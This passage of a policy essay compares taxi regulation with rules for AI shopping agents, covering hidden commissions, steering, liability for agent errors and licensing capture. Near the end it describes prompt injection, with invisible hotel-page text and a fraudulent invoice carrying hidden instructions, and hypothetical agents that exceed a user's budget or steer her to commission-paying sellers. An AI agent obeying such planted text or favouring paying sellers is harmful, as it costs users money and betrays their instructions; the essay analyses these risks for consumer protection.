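A second experiment tested how drivers behave when someone else is paying. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013), two men and two women each told the driver that they were not from Athens and asked for a receipt. In half the rides, the passenger added that an employer would reimburse the fare. LSE Business Review's *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (2017) gives the final results, which cover 400 rides. Mentioning the employer raised the average price by 6.7%. Drivers did not take longer detours, but they overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned an employer, compared with 20% of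 the others.

An AI agent could give a seller the same signal. If it mentions in a message to a hotel that the user's company is paying, the hotel has less reason to offer its best rate. A regulator could test for this by having agents send pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention who is paying.

### Flat fares and watched routes

Flat fares may discourage detours. In New York, Liu and colleagues found that taxi drivers took routes 8% longer than Uber drivers on metered airport trips. They found no such gap on trips between Manhattan and Kennedy airport, for which taxis charged a flat $52, or on short trips within Manhattan, where a detour earns little and the driver can quickly find another passenger.

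Better navigation by Uber drivers does not explain the pattern, because it should have helped them at least as much on the longer trips to Kennedy. The taxi drivers' longer routes generally took more time, so they were not short cuts. Drivers who moved from taxis to Uber began to take more efficient routes, so the difference was not only that the two services had different drivers.

Uber's fares also rose with distance at the time, so its drivers could have gained from detours, but monitoring probably deterred them. Passengers could follow the route on a phone, and they rated 73.5% of trips. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, whereas taxi passengers complained about only one trip in 6,356. Uber supplied data and employed one of the authors, but it had no obvious interest in the finding that flat-fare taxis did as well as its own drivers.

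For years, Las Vegas relied on another section of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which requires taxi drivers to take the most direct route unless the passenger agrees to a different one. IRE's *Cabbies in Nevada taking the long way, preying on locals and tourists* (2014) reports that a 2013 state audit still found that nearly a quarter of trips from the airport to hotels on the Strip were too long, costing passengers about $15 million a year. The Nevada Taxicab Authority, which had 26 officers, issued two tickets for such detours in December 2013.

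In 2019 the authority instead set flat fares of $19, $23 and $27 between the airport and three zones along the Strip. Williams (2019), in *Nevada Taxicab Authority Board Establishes Zone-Based Fares Between Airport and Resort Corridor*, quotes the authority's administrator as saying this would help eliminate "the scourge of long hauling". The evidence from Kennedy airport suggests he was right, because a driver on a flat fare loses time and fuel by taking a detour.

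But regulators can also set prices too high. In 2016 state auditors concluded that Las Vegas cabs were overcharging passengers by $47 million a year, as The Spokesman-Review's *Audit* reported. The auditors blamed a $3 fee for paying by card and a fuel surcharge that had risen while petrol prices were falling. The authority and the owner of a cab company disputed the findings, according to KNPR's *Lucky Cab's Owner Says Audit Of Taxi Industry Flawed* (2016). If both audits were right, these approved charges cost passengers about three times as much as illegal detours did.

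### Prices that rise with demand

A fixed fare also cannot rise when many people want a cab at once, so passengers wait longer. Uber's surge pricing raises fares at such times, which puts off some passengers and attracts more drivers.

*Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) used Uber's data to model what would happen if the company could still set its overall price level but could not use surge pricing. Compared with that case, surge pricing raised the combined benefit to riders, drivers and Uber by 2.15% of gross revenue. Riders alone gained 3.57%, according to the survey *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation*, so drivers and Uber together must have lost about 1.4%. The riders' gain averages roughly 71 cents on a $20 fare, but riders who cannot afford the surge price may well be worse off.

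Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) studied a ride-hailing platform on which drivers bid for trips and passengers choose between cheaper and faster rides. They estimated that tailoring prices to each passenger would increase the total benefit by 5.2% but leave passengers 2.5% worse off, because their share of it would fall.

These results suggest that a provider should be free to charge more when its computers are busy, as long as users see the price first. A fee based on how much a particular user is willing to pay deserves more suspicion, and an AI agent is well placed to work out that amount. The user in the Lisbon example told her agent that she would pay up to €180 a night, and a hotel that learned this would have little reason to offer her a room for €140.

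### When the nightclub pays the driver

Fare rules cover what passengers pay, but some drivers also collect money from the businesses where they take them. Joseph (2019) reports that strip clubs in Las Vegas paid drivers between $20 and $80 for each customer. A cannabis dispensary paid $15 per car, even if nobody in the car bought anything. One club operator told him that such payments took about 55% of the club's revenue, and that the club recovered the money through higher drink prices and other fees.

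The dispensary's director of operations said that he sees a tourist once or twice, but relies on the drivers all year. Such businesses compete for drivers as much as for customers. Hotels could come to treat AI agents the same way, spending money on commissions that they might have spent on better rooms or lower prices.

*Section 706.552* of the Nevada Administrative Code forbids taxi drivers to take money for diverting a customer from a business. Two clubs claimed in court that drivers had broken this rule by telling passengers the clubs were "dumps", Courthouse News reported. But drivers may still recommend a place that pays them, and a passenger who asks where to go has no chosen destination to be diverted from. Most users of AI agents are in the same position. The Lisbon user asked for a quiet hotel near the conference centre without naming one, so a rule against diversion would not have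 protected her.

Clark County, which includes the Las Vegas Strip, banned bars and clubs from paying drivers to bring them customers until it repealed the ban in March 2006. Four years later, a lawyer for clubs that wanted the payments stopped said they were as high as $120 per customer, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *County to again review strip club kickbacks for cabbies*. The repeal may have helped the payments grow, but they were already common enough in 2005 for the state legislature to fight over them, so the ban cannot have worked well.

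The same article describes a professional poker player who went with four friends from cab to cab until they found a driver who would take them to a club for nothing and give them $30 each. Customers can sometimes bargain for a share of a commission, but they have to know about it first. In this case, the $30 only covered the entrance fee.

### How providers earn money from agents

AI companies have chosen different ways to make money. When OpenAI added shopping to ChatGPT in September 2025, it announced that sellers would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that the fee would not affect which products users saw. In early 2026 it began testing ads on ChatGPT's free plan and cheapest paid plan in the United States, and promised that the ads would not influence answers. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its Claude assistant free of advertising.

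Each source of income gives the provider a different reason to depart from what the user wants.

| Source of income | What earns or saves the provider money | Closest taxi equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Doing less work on each task | Flat airport fare |
| Charge by amount of text processed | Long searches and repeated attempts | Meter |
| Percentage commission from sellers | More expensive purchases from sellers that pay more | Payment from a nightclub |
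| Advertising | Attention to sponsors' products | Advertising screen in the back seat |

Suppose the agent in the Lisbon example finds two equally good rooms. One costs €140 a night and carries no commission, while the other costs €175 and carries a 15% commission. Over three nights, booking the second earns the provider about €79 and costs the user an extra €105. Both rooms are within her limit, so she has no reason to object.

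A provider that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra when its agent books a more expensive room, but it saves money if the agent stops searching early. A taxi driver on a flat fare also wants to finish quickly, but his passenger will notice if he stops short of her hotel, while a user cannot see how early her agent stopped searching. Flat fees are therefore a less complete remedy for agents than for taxis, and a regulator that encouraged them would also need to test how thoroughly agents search.

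### Shelf position and labels

Sellers and shops can influence an agent without paying its provider. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and let leading AI models buy from it. They randomly varied the products' positions on the page, prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure how much each affected what the models bought.

All the models favoured products in the top row but differed in which columns they preferred. They were less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose one endorsed by the shop. Like people, they preferred lower prices and better ratings, but some models gave far more weight to these than others did. When a seller used AI to make small changes to a product's description, the product's share of sales could rise substantially.

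The agents in the mock shop penalized sponsored products, whereas most of the 23 models in the tests described earlier recommended them over cheaper equivalents. The results probably differ because the mock-shop agents worked only for the buyer and had no instructions to serve an advertiser. If so, models have no general tendency to favor sponsored products, and their recommendations depend more on the provider's instructions.

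A shop could exploit agents' tendency to pick the top row by selling places there, as many already do on pages shown to human customers. A rule about providers' commissions would not cover these sales. Providers could, at almost no expense, weaken the tendency by shuffling the listings before passing them to the model.

A shop that runs its own agent doesn't need commissions to influence what the agent recommends. The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher warn in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, that dominant retail platforms could have their agents favour the platforms' own products. They add that such bias may be much harder to detect in software than in a salesperson.

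### What loyalty would require

Agency law has long dealt with people who profit from work they do for others. Kolt sets out what the duty of loyalty forbids a human agent to do:

- gain materially from a transaction made on the principal's behalf;
- support the other side in the deal;
- compete with the principal or help her competitors;
- use her property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or someone else's.

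A hidden commission from the Lisbon hotel would break the first of these rules. Telling the hotel that the user would pay up to €180 might break the last. But a principal who knows the relevant facts can agree to let her agent take a commission.

Kolt notes that evidence of AI agents pursuing interests of their own is limited but growing. But profit-seeking companies build them, so nobody should expect them to be loyal to users by default. He argues that a duty of loyalty would help because users may not know about a conflict of interest, and the duty would also cover whatever users' instructions leave out.

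Loyalty is difficult to apply to software. Kolt suggests that translating it into rules for AI agents is, on some level, the same problem as aligning them with human intentions, which researchers have not solved. Commissions are a comparatively easy part of the problem because a regulator can find them in the provider's accounts without establishing what the model "knew" or why it chose one hotel over another.

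Kolt also discusses a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty. If the provider took a commission on the €175 room, a court would assume the booking was disloyal unless the provider could show how it served the user. The provider would need a record of the rooms its agent rejected. Warner's bill, which bans self-dealing by agents, would instead presume that a certified provider had complied. For hidden commissions, a presumption of disloyalty makes more sense because the provider holds the evidence.

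### Fix the fee, disclose the commission, or ban it

The best argument for fixing the fee is the flat taxi fare at Kennedy airport. It removed drivers' reason to take a detour, so nobody had to check the route. Users who pay for an AI agent by the amount of text it processes have a problem similar to that of passengers on a meter, because they cannot tell whether a long search was necessary.

However, the benefit came from the form of the fare, and a regulator can control the form without choosing the amount. It could require providers to quote a price or a maximum before each task, as ride-hailing apps do before each trip. Setting the amount would be much harder. The cost of running an agent can vary thirtyfold between attempts at the same task, and an official price could soon be outdated, like the fuel surcharge in Las Vegas. A fixed fee would also leave the hotel's commission unregulated.

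Disclosure is cheaper and still lets users choose a free agent funded by commissions. Bartholomew and Becher propose standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that would show which sources an agent uses, how it weighs its recommendations and whether it favours affiliated sellers. The fall in detours on Uber trips suggests that visibility can deter cheating even when drivers would gain from it.

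But Uber's passengers could see the route, whereas a notice that "we may earn a commission" does not show the user a better room. Such notices can even mislead. In an experiment that two FTC economists published in 2004, more than 500 mortgage customers compared loans, and many chose a more expensive one when they saw how much the broker would earn. A useful disclosure would put the alternative next to the choice: "This hotel pays us €79. A similar room nearby costs €105 less." A provider that steers users for profit will not mention the cheaper room unless the law requires it.

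A ban on commissions protects users without requiring them to read or understand anything. It also removes the agent's motive to favour sellers who pay commission, so the regulator does not have to prove that a particular booking was disloyal. Since the end of 2012, Britain has required financial advisers to charge their clients for investment advice instead of taking commission from the companies that sell the investments. Some advisers then stopped serving people with small savings, who were unwilling to pay the full cost.

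An AI agent costs far less to run than a human adviser, so a ban on commissions should price out fewer people, but it would still hurt some. Suppose a user makes 30 purchases a year averaging $100, and sellers pay a commission of 3%. The provider earns $90 a year from her and would have to charge her $7.50 a month to replace that income. A free agent with a slight bias might be better than no agent for someone who buys little or has little money.

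On balance, the taxi evidence favours banning payments that depend on which seller the agent picks, while leaving providers to set their own fees. In New York, detours ended when drivers' gain from a longer route changed. In Nevada, forbidding detours achieved little while the meter still rewarded them. The evidence on steering is weaker, consisting mostly of what drivers, club owners and lawyers told reporters. Nobody seems to have measured what passengers lost or whether the old county ban reduced it. That ban also shows that payments continue if nobody checks. AI providers, however, receive their payments through company accounts, which are easier to audit than the cash drivers received at nightclubs.

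The rule would need to cover payments under other names. A hotel chain might pay a "marketing fee" that rises with its bookings, or give the provider cheap access to its data. Shops that run their own agents would need a separate rule against favouring their own products, because they profit from the sale itself.

A milder version would let sellers pay commissions but require the provider to pass the money on to the user. The €175 room would then come with a rebate of about €26 a night, for a net price of about €149. A loyal agent would still book the €140 room because it is cheaper. To get the booking, the more expensive hotel would have to offer the user a better price, since paying her agent would no longer help.

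## Which customer protections carry over, and who bears the loss?

A legislature could copy taxi law's passenger protections without its caps and fare rules, but each protection raises some difficulty when software does the work.

| Protection for passengers | Counterpart for users of AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Background check on the driver | Check on the provider's owners, finances and past breaches | A banned company can return under a new name |
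| Visible badge | An identity that a shop or bank can verify | Other software may use the same identity |
| Vehicle insurance | Insurance or a bond that pays for faulty purchases | One fault can hit thousands of users on the same day |
| Trip record | Log of the agent's actions and what led to them | The provider writes and keeps the log |
| Duty to accept passengers | Equal service for every user | Users cannot see what other users were offered |
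| Complaints office | One place to claim | Several companies can blame one another |
| Suspension of the driver | Power to stop the agent or its provider | Users may be halfway through a trip |

### Drivers behind other people's accounts

Uber received its first London licence in 2012. In September 2017, Transport for London (TfL) refused to renew Uber's licence. TfL criticised how Uber reported serious crimes and obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks, according to its statement in EMTA's *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* (2017). It also objected to Uber's explanation of Greyball, software that could keep officials from seeing the full app. In June 2018, the Chief Magistrate granted Uber a 15-month licence with strict monitoring, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018).

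Within weeks, people began putting their own photographs on other drivers' accounts, which a change to Uber's systems had made possible, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019). A passenger who compared the driver with the photograph in the app would have seen a match, even though Uber had checked somebody else. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people used other drivers' accounts like this, and the fraud affected 14,788 trips, according to the judgment of Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020). None of those trips was insured. Some of the drivers had no licence, including one whose licence TfL had revoked.

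By November 2018 Uber had found a man's photograph on a woman's profile. It dismissed the driver, changed the software and assumed it had solved the problem. Its notice to TfL did not mention fraud. More cases appeared in February and March 2019. Uber's engineers thought the flaw affected only one version of the app when it affected two, so their next audit missed 13 drivers. Uber needed four audits to find all 24 people. Its London board did not hear of the problem until late March. In May, while Uber was still investigating, it gave TfL the impression that it had fixed the flaw.

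TfL refused to renew the licence again in November 2019, and Uber kept operating while it appealed. By the hearing in September 2020, Uber's staff were checking each driver's documents at least four times, and rule breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. The judge found that Uber had mishandled the fraud through "misplaced optimism" but had not tried to hide it, and he granted an 18-month licence. The chair of Uber's London board conceded that Uber had made some of the improvements in reaction to TfL.

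Uber had checked the account holders adequately, but nothing tied the check to the person driving that evening. An AI agent's registration can similarly fail to match the software in use. Suppose a provider registers an agent that has passed an exam, and the agent signs its orders with a digital key. If an employee later gives the key to a cheaper model, or a thief copies it, shops will still see a valid signature. A shop that checks the register at each purchase can reject a key that the regulator has revoked, but it cannot tell which software is using a valid one. To tie the key to the registered version, the provider would need secure hardware that releases it only to that version.

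Britain has no such system yet. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA's Mills Review calls for companies to be able to verify both the person who grants authority and the AI agent that uses it, but that the UK does not define agent identity. The FCA plans a framework covering identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

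### Insurance and records

In 2018, twelve Uber drivers worked without the right insurance, and two of them accounted for more than 1,400 bookings. Uber then arranged for insurers to send it insurance documents directly, which exposed forgeries it had missed. A register of AI agents should likewise get proof of insurance from the insurer, because an uninsured provider has an incentive to forge a certificate.

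The amount of insurance required is harder to copy. A car crash can injure someone badly, but crashes happen one at a time, so California could set a minimum of $1 million per incident. A faulty purchase costs far less, but a bad update can cause 50,000 of them in a day. If each costs a user $600, users lose $30 million in total. A policy that pays up to $1 million per claim but no more than $5 million a year would cover a sixth of that, so a regulator should set a minimum for the yearly total as well as for each claim.

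Uber could count the affected trips from its trip records, but the records did not show who had driven. It did not know any of the impostors' identities until April 2019. The count was not entirely reliable either, because Uber first reported 123 affected trips for one driver and later 79.

An AI agent's log will have the same weakness if it lists only purchases. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, recommends recording the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs, and why the agent did or did not ask for confirmation. Warner's bill would require much less. The log should also identify the model and system prompt, so an investigator can tell which software made the purchase. This log would reveal a lot about the user's habits and finances, so the provider should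 have to protect it and eventually delete it.

### Refused rides

A duty to accept passengers matters most to people whom drivers would rather avoid. In *The Equalizer*, published in Transfers Magazine, Anne Brown describes sending 18 students to order more than 1,700 rides in Los Angeles in late 2017. She matched the students closely in age, dress and passenger rating. They phoned for taxis and used the Uber and Lyft apps.

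| | Taxis | Uber and Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24.3 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Extra wait for Black riders compared with white riders | 10 minutes 30 seconds | 52 seconds (Uber), 64 seconds (Lyft) |
| Extra cancellations for Black riders | 11 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Requests that ended without a ride | Nearly 20% | 0.3% |

Taxis cancelled on Black riders more than a quarter of the time, compared with about 15% for white riders. Uber and Lyft did better. When one of their drivers cancelled, the app found another driver, whereas a taxi passenger usually had to start again. A stricter law does not explain why the apps did better, because California already banned racial discrimination by businesses, including taxi companies.

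*Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Boston in which passengers took nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides on set routes, some under names that sound African American and some under names that sound white. Uber drivers, who saw the name only after accepting a trip, were about twice as likely to cancel on passengers with African American-sounding names. The names made no difference to Lyft's cancellation rate, but this does not show that Lyft drivers treated everyone equally, because they saw the name before accepting and could simply ignore the request. Brown did find a gap on Lyft in Los Angeles.

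AI agents could discriminate in a way that, like ignoring a request, leaves no record of a refusal. An agent might infer a user's race or income from her name and address, then leave out the better offers. A regulator could repeat the Boston test by sending the same request under different names. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad outcomes from 5% to 10%, it would need about 430 requests for each group of names. Providers could also prevent some discrimination by sellers if their agents withheld the user's name until the seller committed to a price.

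A platform can also turn away the agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts. The court found that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. The case went to an appeals court. If the ruling stands, blind customers who rely on an agent to use a shop's website could lose that help unless Congress gives agents a right of access, as Warner proposes.

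### When the seller has the better agent

Even an agent that treats all its users alike may get them worse deals than a rival agent would. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models bargain with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The researchers gave both sides the retail price, but gave only the seller the wholesale cost and only the buyer a budget. The models exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds, and the researchers measured the discount as a percentage of the retail price.

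The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model overall, was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, or $780 on a car with a retail price of $30,000. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its discount varied by 14.9 points, or $4,470 on the same car, depending on which model was selling. A user with a weak agent could therefore lose a lot when a dealer upgrades its own agent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sums may be different now, but newer models will help sellers as well as buyers.

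Buyers with large budgets also settled sooner, although they had instructions to get the lowest possible price. A user might do better by giving her agent a budget close to what she hopes to pay and raising it only if the agent fails.

A duty of equal service does not fit this problem well, because a provider may reserve its best model for users who pay more, just as a taxi company may charge more for a larger car. Unlike a taxi passenger, who can see the size of the car, a user may not be able to tell how much better the paid agent is. Regulators could require the provider to publish the difference in dollars, for example that its free agent pays $400 more for a typical used car than its paid one.

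### Complaints and suspension

Passengers did complain to Uber that drivers did not match their photographs in the app, but its regional manager said 97 to 98% of these complaints were mistaken, so staff had to pick out the few real cases. Staff also made errors with much clearer complaints. Three drivers kept their accounts after serious incidents of sexual misconduct in 2016 and 2017, and Uber discovered this only through an audit in late 2019.

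A user whose agent has made a bad purchase may not know whom to complain to, because the provider, the model developer, the seller and the bank were all involved. Ashfords warns that each may describe itself as a minor intermediary. A legislature could require the provider to answer every complaint within a fixed time, then recover the money from whichever company was at fault. Users also need a button that stops the agent at once, so they do not have to wait for a regulator to suspend it.

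Suspension has to apply to the people behind an agent as well as to its name. TfL found that another flaw had let drivers whom Uber had dismissed or suspended open new accounts and carry passengers again.

### A $900 room on a $300 budget

Suppose a user tells her agent to spend at most $300 on a hotel for one night. It uses her saved card to book a $900 room that she cannot cancel. She finds out an hour later.

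Under agency law, if a human travel agent had done this, the hotel could normally keep the $900, because it did not know about the customer's limit and could reasonably believe that the agent was acting for her. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The agent would owe her the loss because he went beyond his instructions. That loss is $600 if she stays in the room, since she was willing to spend $300, and $900 if she has no use for it.

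An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe its principal anything. In July 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked whether the principal is therefore responsible at all times. He warned that people might then have to restrict their agents in ways that hold back innovation, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026).

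She can try to recover the money from the provider by arguing that it was her legal agent or that it broke its contract with her. An American court accepted a related argument at an early stage of a case against Workday, a maker of HR software, letting discrimination claims proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Even if she wins, the provider's terms may limit what she gets. If they cap liability at one year's fees and she pays $20 a month, she can recover at most $240.

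The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people cancel some mistaken transactions. One provision applies when two parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them follows it. For example, Consumer Reports explains that a user and a shop could agree that the shop will confirm any purchase above the user's limit. If the shop doesn't confirm one, the user may be able to reverse it. Few users, however, have such an agreement with a business they have never heard of.

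Another provision protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a business's automated system, such as typing 11 nights instead of 1. She can cancel if the system gave her no chance to correct the error, as long as she reports it promptly and has not benefited from the purchase. This fits the case of the $900 room badly because her agent made the mistake. The hotel's site probably also displayed a summary before payment, and the agent clicked "confirm".

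**Card and bank rules.** American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. If a customer gives her agent the card and tells it to book a hotel, her bank will probably call the payment authorised. The debit card rules also generally exclude payments by anyone she gave her card to, until she tells the bank to stop them. Both sets of rules refer to a "person", so lawyers can still argue about how they apply to software.

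California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If she sues in California, the provider cannot defend itself by arguing that the model exceeded the limit on its own.

However, AB 316 removes a defence without giving her a new claim. She still has to prove that the provider broke its contract or was careless, and it can still argue that her instructions were unclear. Courts also generally do not award damages for carelessness when the only loss is financial, as hers was. The law also applies to users, so she could not blame the software if her agent made a string of false bookings and a hotel sued her.

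The user will therefore probably pay the hotel and get back part of the money at best. This is a poor result, because she had sensibly set a limit. The provider could have enforced it with a virtual card that declines any payment above $300, but instead relied on the model to follow a written instruction. Some buyers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues went over budget despite instructions to reject any offer above it.

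The provider can also spread the cost of refunds across all bookings. If one booking in 10,000 contains a $600 error, refunds would add 6 cents to the cost of each. The main objection is that users who regret a purchase could falsely claim to have set a limit, but a log of the original instruction would settle most of those disputes.

### Hidden text on the seller's page

Now suppose the agent chose the $900 room because the hotel's page contained text, invisible to people, that told AI agents to treat the price as approved. The hotel cannot claim that it reasonably relied on the authority of an agent it tricked, so the user should be able to cancel the contract. She also has a better case against the provider, because this kind of attack, called prompt injection, is well known and the provider should have guarded against it. AB 316 again stops the provider from blaming the model. If an outsider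 planted the text in a guest review, however, the hotel is innocent, and the user's position against it is much the same as in the first example.

If the hotel does not exist, she has nobody to sue, and whether she gets her money back depends on how she paid. American credit card holders can dispute a charge for something they never received. In Britain, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act can also make the card company liable when a seller breaks a contract or misleads a buyer. But the consumer group Which? warns that banks may refuse such claims if the customer bought through an AI agent.

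Bank transfers are harder to recover. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026) gives the example of a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

Britain has two refund schemes, and neither clearly applies. Banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but this customer did authorise its agent to pay invoices. Banks must also refund most victims who are tricked into making a transfer themselves, but the rules define the fraud as one that deceives "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software. Under this second scheme, the sending and receiving banks share the cost equally, up to £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026). Freshfields adds that if the scheme did cover agents, banks could face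 large losses because agents can make many payments quickly. It suggests that banks negotiate contracts to share the risk with the agents' developers.

### Judging the authority and the payment separately

The British Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which closed in October, asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for AI agents, but does not propose an answer.

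The most concrete suggestion is in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which expects that regulators may split authorisation into two stages. They would ask what the user originally allowed the agent to do, and then whether each payment stayed within those limits. If a user gave the agent £100 a month to spend, for example, she would have authorised the budget, and each purchase would then be checked against it. The company that deployed the agent might bear some responsibility for a purchase that exceeded the budget.

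This would help the user whose agent booked the $900 room. At present her bank can argue that she authorised the payment by giving the agent her card. Under the two-stage test, she authorised a hotel booking of up to $300, so the $900 payment was outside that authority. The bank could refund her and claim the money from the provider, which built the agent that broke the limit.

A payment of £280 to a fake hotel is a harder case, because it is within the budget. She would have to argue that she had authorised payment only for a real room. Ashfords gives other examples of agents that stay within a broad permission but still do something the user did not expect, such as paying a genuine invoice twice. It argues that people will not trust agents if users bear all such losses, and that useful services may become uneconomic if providers bear them all.

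More precise permissions would reduce disputes. A business could let its agent pay only existing suppliers, using bank details that a person has verified, which would have prevented payment of the false invoice. If the permission is still unclear, the provider should bear the burden of proof, as with hidden commissions, and would lose the dispute if it had not kept the log.

Pinsent Masons also suggests that shops might have to verify an agent's authority before they complete a sale. The agent could present a digital token, valid for a short time and a limited purpose. A hotel, for example, should be able to use the token to check whether the agent may pay a particular price without learning the user's limit. The token should allow only one or two checks per booking, or the hotel could find the limit by trying one price after another.

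## How licensing came to protect incumbents, and whether it would again

Every licence that protects customers also keeps some sellers out, which benefits the sellers already in the market even when it does not benefit customers. Friedman therefore expected people in a trade to push for stricter licensing. George Stigler, another Chicago economist, later tried to explain why they so often get it.

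### Why a small group beats a large one

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Economists call this regulatory capture.

The argument depends on who has enough at stake to act. Suppose a city of eight million people has 10,000 taxi licences, and the shortage of cabs earns each holder an extra $50,000 a year. This extra income is a scarcity rent, which holders earn only because the law keeps others out. Together they gain $500 million a year, and if residents share the cost equally, each pays $62.50. A holder would gladly give $2,000 a year to politicians who support the cap, and if every holder did, the total would be $20 million. Residents outnumber holders 800 to one, but few would take a morning off work to save $62.50, and most will never learn that they are paying it.

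Stigler also asked why industries lobby for limits on entry when they could ask for cash. He answered that a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The federal board that regulated American airlines, for example, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

An industry that cannot shut out a rival may try to handicap it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station. If it served two or more, and so competed with the railway, the limit was 7,000 pounds.

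Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that some of his evidence can be explained without industry influence. He found that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways there had less reason to object. But those states may have had fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. His theory also fits badly with the deregulation of airlines and trucking in the United States in the late 1970s and early 1980s. And a rule can benefit both an industry and the public, so taxi owners' profits from caps do not prove that the caps were bad. The cities that tried to remove the caps provide better evidence.

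### How a cap becomes an asset

If a licence brings in an extra $50,000 a year and a buyer could earn 5% on his money elsewhere, he should be willing to pay up to $50,000 ÷ 0.05, or $1 million, for it. At that price, the seller gets the whole benefit of the cap. A buyer who borrows the million at 5% pays $50,000 a year in interest, which leaves him with what he would have earned in a city without a cap. If the city then removes the cap, the licence becomes worthless, but he still owes the million.

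Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, used this reasoning to explain why programmes meant to help an industry often leave its members no better off than anyone else. Only the first holders gain, but ending the programme would cause current holders large losses, so they fight to keep it.

Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concluded that New York could not deregulate its cabs without wiping out the savings of owner-drivers. He doubted that phasing out the cap would work either, because nobody would want to buy an asset that was certain to lose value. But people routinely buy leases that expire, and pay less for them. At a 5% discount rate, the right to earn $50,000 a year is worth $1 million if it never ends and about $623,000 if it ends in 20 years. Announcing that the cap would end in 20 years would therefore cost a holder about $377,000, while ending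 it immediately would cost the full $1 million. A bigger problem is that holders would have 20 years to lobby for a reversal.

Buying back the licences from 10,000 holders at $1 million each would cost $10 billion. Interest on that at 5% would be $500 million a year, the same amount residents were already paying because of the cap, so they would gain only shorter waits and extra trips. A buyout is cheap only in the early years, before scarcity has pushed up the price of a licence.

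### New York's million-dollar medallions

New York medallions went from a nominal fee to more than $1 million and most of the way back.

| Year | Approximate price of a medallion |
|---|---|
| 1937 | $10 |
| 1947 | $2,500 |
| 2002 | $200,000 |
| 2014 | More than $1 million |
| 2017 | $186,000 |
| 2021 | $100,000 |

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, calculated that taxi medallions gained more than 2,700% in value between 1975 and 2013, compared with 1,675% for the Dow Jones share index. But while medallion prices quintupled between 2002 and 2014, drivers' incomes hardly rose, according to a 2019 investigation by Brian Rosenthal of the *New York Times*.

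A change in buyers' expectations can explain an increase like that. If buyers expect a medallion's scarcity rent to stay at $10,000 a year, the medallion is worth $200,000 at a 5% discount rate. If they expect the rent to grow by 4% a year forever, it is worth $10,000 ÷ (0.05 − 0.04), or $1 million.

Lenders made it easy to act on such hopes. Rosenthal found that they increasingly lent drivers the full price, let them pay only the interest, and required them to repay the principal within a few years. A driver then had to refinance, which he could do only while prices did not fall.

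The city also profited from high prices. It sold new medallions at auction, advertised them as a good investment and taxed private sales. Rosenthal put the city's total income from medallions at more than $855 million. When the state authorised up to 2,000 more medallions alongside the green cabs, the mayor's budget counted on about $1 billion from the sales. The taxi commission was therefore supposed to protect drivers from a price bubble that helped fund city services.

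Then Uber and Lyft offered passengers rides that the cap didn't cover, and medallion prices collapsed. Rosenthal counted more than 950 owners who had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. In 2020 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, accused the city of fraudulently inflating medallion prices and demanded $810 million for the owners.

In November 2021, after drivers had spent two weeks on hunger strike, Marblegate, an investment firm that had become the largest lender, agreed to cut qualifying loans to $200,000. Many drivers had owed more than $500,000. The city paid $30,000 of the reduced loan as a grant and guaranteed the remaining $170,000. Under the final terms, a driver pays $1,234 a month for 25 years. Lenders absorbed much of the loss and taxpayers took on the risk of default, while the people who had sold their medallions near the peak price kept the money.

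### Dublin's court ruling

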